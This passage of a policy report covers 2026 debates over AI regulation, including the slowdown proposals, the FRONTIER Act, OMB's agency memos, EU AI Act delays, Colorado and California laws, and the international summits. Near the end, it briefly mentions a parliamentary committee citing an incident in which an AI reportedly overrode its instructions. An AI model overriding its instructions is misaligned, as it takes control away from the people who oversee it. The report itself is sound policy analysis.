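Amodei's essay led critics to repeat nearly every charge from 2023 about the motives behind AI warnings. Sacks, who had left his White House post, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He argued that if they feared superintelligence, they could agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects his reply and several others.

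| Critic | Objection in 2026 | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere | The companies want to bend competition rules and form "a cartel by any other name" | Competes with them |
| Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face | A few laboratories cannot solve safety "behind closed doors" | Hosts open models |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | Laboratories raise security fears to create demand for their own security products | Sells the chips for training |

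Huang spoke shortly before the essay appeared. Delangue's objection was partly constructive, since Hugging Face asked to join Anthropic's programme for outside evaluators.

In his reply, Sacks overlooked why the companies wanted the government involved. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, and competitors that agree to slow down together might break antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked for an exemption. Altman thought the companies could start without waiting for one. Sacks was right to the extent that each company could take some steps alone, and both had promised to admit evaluators.

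The word "cartel" fits Amodei's second step better than his first, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce are acting as a cartel does, whatever their reasons. The leaders might profit from a limit on every company, which could preserve their advantage for years. A limit on only the most advanced companies could let rivals catch up, which would defeat the purpose of a cartel.

Some of the critics also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* connects METR with Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, which helped to fund METR and whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Politico's articles used the same method, which proves little about METR's findings. The American Conservative also claims that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate Anthropic. This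 claim is more troubling, because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient.

In August Sacks had already attacked Hassabis's plan for a standards body. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while tests delayed American models. Delay is a real drawback of testing before release, but Hassabis wanted the reviews to be voluntary at first.

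PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) revived Andreessen's claim from late 2024 that Biden's officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would protect and control two or three large companies. Andreessen did not name the officials and said he was partly paraphrasing. Biden's executive order contained no such plan, so the claim depends on his account.

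Critics on the left also accepted part of the charge of regulatory capture, but their conclusion was the opposite of Sacks's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public, and he did not want the industry to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

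*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) answered the claim that companies had invented the danger. It cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. It also pointed out that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This answers Huang well, but Gomez's objection stands even if the danger is real.

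### Congress at the end of 2026

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a federal law that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself without human involvement. He still called a full stop neither possible nor desirable.

The elections had given Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts bipartisan bills on frontier safety. One incoming Democrat, William Lawrence of Michigan, has called for a pause in AI development.

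The change was already visible in the main House bill. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

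On 19 November Trahan proposed to make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Under her proposal, investors who had hoped for a single, light national law would get a federal law on top of the state ones.

The dispute over state laws did not follow party lines. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed the three-year provision in the original bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state borders and the states to deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

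Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections. Blocking a law also takes fewer votes than passing one. The group's spokesman pointed out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will be four votes short, and Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

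## What the present-harms argument changed in law and at later summits

Ethics scholars and rights groups thought extinction warnings were drawing attention away from present harms, which were the subject of many of the state laws that investors wanted Congress to override. Between 2023 and 2026 the scholars and rights groups won binding rules in the United States and Europe. Governments then weakened, postponed or replaced several of these rules, in some cases before anyone had to comply.

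| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo on federal AI, March 2024 | Federal agencies | Test AI that affects rights or safety, and reduce discrimination | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Replacement memo, April 2025 | Federal agencies | Test and monitor "high-impact" AI, or stop using it | In force |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Anyone who sells or uses AI in the EU | Avoid listed practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
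| EU AI Act, fundamental-rights impact assessments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Assess the danger to people's rights before using a high-risk system | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Developers and users of AI for important decisions | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Repealed in May 2026, never in force |
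| Colorado's replacement law | Mainly businesses that use such AI | Tell people, explain bad outcomes, offer human review | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Employers | Never dismiss or discipline a worker on AI output alone | Due on 1 July 2027 |

### The US government's own use of AI

In his October 2023 executive order, President Biden told departments to write guidance on AI in tenant screening and in hiring by government contractors, and to report on its use in criminal justice. He also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies operate, to require minimum practices wherever the government's own use of AI affected people's rights or safety.

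Biden took many of these practices from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the ideas to 2014, when civil rights groups, academics and Obama administration officials began to study the harm that "big data" could cause. Sorelle Friedler helped write the blueprint and contributed to the first memo, so she is partly describing her own work. OMB published a 26-page draft of the memo two days after Biden signed the order, so it must have started writing earlier. The memo therefore came from a decade of work on present harms, and the extinction warnings of 2023 did not stop it.

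The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems. They had to test a system in realistic conditions, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the staff who used it. If the system affected people's rights, they also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, notify people harmed by a decision, let them ask a person to reconsider it, and offer a way to opt out, with some exceptions. Even simple statistical formulas counted as AI, including one the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI that year.

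In a statement on its website, the American Civil Liberties Union called the memo "only a step" because national security agencies and state governments could still use AI largely unchecked. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirements. Rights groups had asked for tighter conditions on such exemptions in comments collected in CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024).

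After President Trump rescinded Biden's order, OMB replaced the memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies must still test and monitor high-impact systems, assess their effects, give people a way to appeal, and stop using any system whose risks they cannot reduce. Friedler and Selbst were surprised by how much survived. The requirements survived partly because Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring OMB to issue such guidance, so the new administration could rewrite the rules but not simply abolish them.

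In the new memo, OMB removed the duty to notify people harmed by a decision and the option to opt out. It also dropped most uses of AI in education from the list of systems that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and deleted the words "equity" and "bias" throughout. In its 2024 memo, OMB had told agencies to reduce harmful bias even if it was legal, while the new memo refers only to violations of the law.

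This change matters because software often discriminates without anyone intending it. Suppose a fraud program flags 12 per cent of honest applicants from one ethnic group and 4 per cent from another, without using ethnicity as an input. The 2024 memo would have required the agency to deal with the gap, but the 2025 memo requires this only if the gap is unlawful. That same month, Trump declared that the government would no longer treat unequal results as discrimination without proof of intent. Friedler and Selbst think he misstated the law, but his declaration gives an excuse to officials who want to ignore the gap. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the core requirements survived "on paper" but that it was unclear how faithfully agencies would follow them.

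### The EU's bans and delayed duties

The EU AI Act went further because it also covers private companies. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted to ban more practices and to require fundamental-rights impact assessments. Neither change suggests that the warnings had distracted it from present harms. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 (Mondaq, *OMB Directs Agencies To Accelerate AI Adoption And Devise Governance Strategy*). They cover social scoring, mass-collecting faces from the internet for recognition databases, predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, and reading emotions at work or school. Some bans have large exceptions. For example, employers may read emotions for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in the street to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

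An organisation carrying out an impact assessment must describe who a high-risk system will affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and what will happen if it goes wrong. It must then notify a regulator. Most private employers are exempt, even if they use AI to choose between job applicants, but the Act requires them to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties six days before they were due. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, had applied since August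 2025, and the EU left them in place.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used in important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, insurance and medical care. Developers would have had to assess the risks and report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. Small businesses, schools and hospitals complained that they could face penalties for bias that came from somebody else's open-source system, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026).

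Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that Governor Polis replaced the law in response to federal pressure and xAI's lawsuit. The lawsuit is an unlikely cause because it began in April, after a working group of businesses, consumer groups and others had agreed on a replacement in March with Polis's support. Local opposition had already persuaded legislators to delay the original law.

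Under the replacement, a business must tell people when AI will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain it in plain language, and they can correct false information and ask for a human review. The business must keep records for three years, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that the attorney general must first finish the detailed rules and that business groups have asked for more time to comply.

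Under the Trump administration, OMB kept the testing requirement but dropped the notice to people harmed. Colorado still requires such a notice, but it removed the general duty to prevent discrimination. A rejected applicant there will be able to learn why the software gave her a low score, but she will not easily find out whether it also gives low scores to thousands of similar people, because that takes records for the whole group.

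Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It deals with dismissal by algorithm, one of the harms in the unions' open letter before the Bletchley Park summit. If an employer primarily relies on an AI system to dismiss or discipline someone, a person must check the decision against the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot confirm, and must tell the worker in writing that AI was involved. These rules should make it harder for a manager to approve the software's decision without thinking. But as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, the law does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the AI was only one of several factors.

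Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Along with SB 947, he signed a ban on using AI surveillance to read workers' emotions and a rule that employers must say in layoff notices when automation caused the job losses. The ban and the layoff notice rule take effect in January 2027.

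### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea made innovation and inclusion themes of the Seoul summit alongside safety. The most concrete result still concerned extreme risks. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. Leaders met by video, which gave campaigners little chance to approach them.

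The Paris summit in February 2025 came much closer to what the critics of Bletchley had wanted. Its organisers called it the AI Action Summit, made the future of work and AI in the public interest two of its five themes, and consulted the public and civil society beforehand. It drew more than a thousand people from over 100 countries, whereas the British had limited Bletchley to about 100 people. In the final statement, governments promised to study AI's effects on workplaces and its use of energy, but they created no enforceable rights for workers or for people harmed by AI.

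Safety researchers complained that the wider agenda had pushed catastrophic risk aside. Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Their criticism was justified, because the companies' safety plans were due by then and leaders gave the plans little attention. Britain refused to sign the statement, partly because the text included too little about national security. The United States did not sign either.

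At the Paris summit, attention shifted from catastrophic risk to investment and opposition to regulation, as well as to present harms. President Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France, and Vice President Vance attacked European regulation and talk of safety. A union leader who wanted stronger protection for workers had as much reason to be disappointed as Bengio did.

India made "people, planet and progress" the themes of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country, which addressed one of the complaints about Bletchley, and its exhibition was open to the public. Only one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, so catastrophic risk was a much smaller part of the agenda than in 2023.

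### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in his department would handle.

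In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). But when Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. Kyle therefore narrowed the institute's stated remit, even if its researchers had done little work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

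Kyle kept some present dangers in the remit alongside future ones. He set up a team on criminal misuse and included fraud and child sexual abuse, both of which AI already makes worse. He also kept the possibility of risks "from the models themselves". Most of what he dropped was harm from ordinary decisions by employers, banks and public offices, which security agencies do not usually investigate.

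On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, asked for an AI bill covering both present harms and the dangers of more powerful systems. It called for a single regulator and objected that existing law applies mostly to AI's users rather than its designers, according to its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee was concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. It also cited OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI can override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. It proposed prohibitions ranging from reading people's emotions to developing very powerful systems such as AGI, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

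The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable" under existing law. Lawyers at Brabners doubted that one regulator could know enough about every industry. The government was due to reply by 14 November, but three days after that date Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, still described the reply as expected. An earlier promise of a bill had offered rights groups little. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

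### Whether one agenda gained at the other's expense

In national law the two agendas mostly advanced and were reversed together. Biden's order covered both, and Trump rescinded both parts at once. The rules on agencies' use of AI survived better than the reports on frontier models because Congress had required guidance on agencies' use. Alarm about powerful AI was at its height in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slower pace. The British committee's report and California's employment laws came the same month. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, Newsom criticised Trump for failing to pass federal rules while industry leaders were warning of the risks. Those warnings did not prevent Newsom from acting on present harms, and they may have helped him justify it.

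There are counterexamples. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and vetoed the first bill on AI and dismissals. In 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept those for the most powerful models in force. The number of companies affected explains this better than distraction does. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to a few large developers. A law on hiring software or automated decisions applies to thousands of employers, banks, schools and hospitals, so legislators hear from many more opponents of such laws, whether or not anybody is worried about extinction.

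The agendas competed more directly where time or staff was limited. Most of the two-day Bletchley summit was about frontier risks, while much of the Paris summit was about other subjects. Britain's institute had a single budget and staff, which Kyle assigned to security. The distraction argument is therefore stronger for a summit or a research institute than for a legislature, which can pass an employment law and a frontier safety law in the same session.
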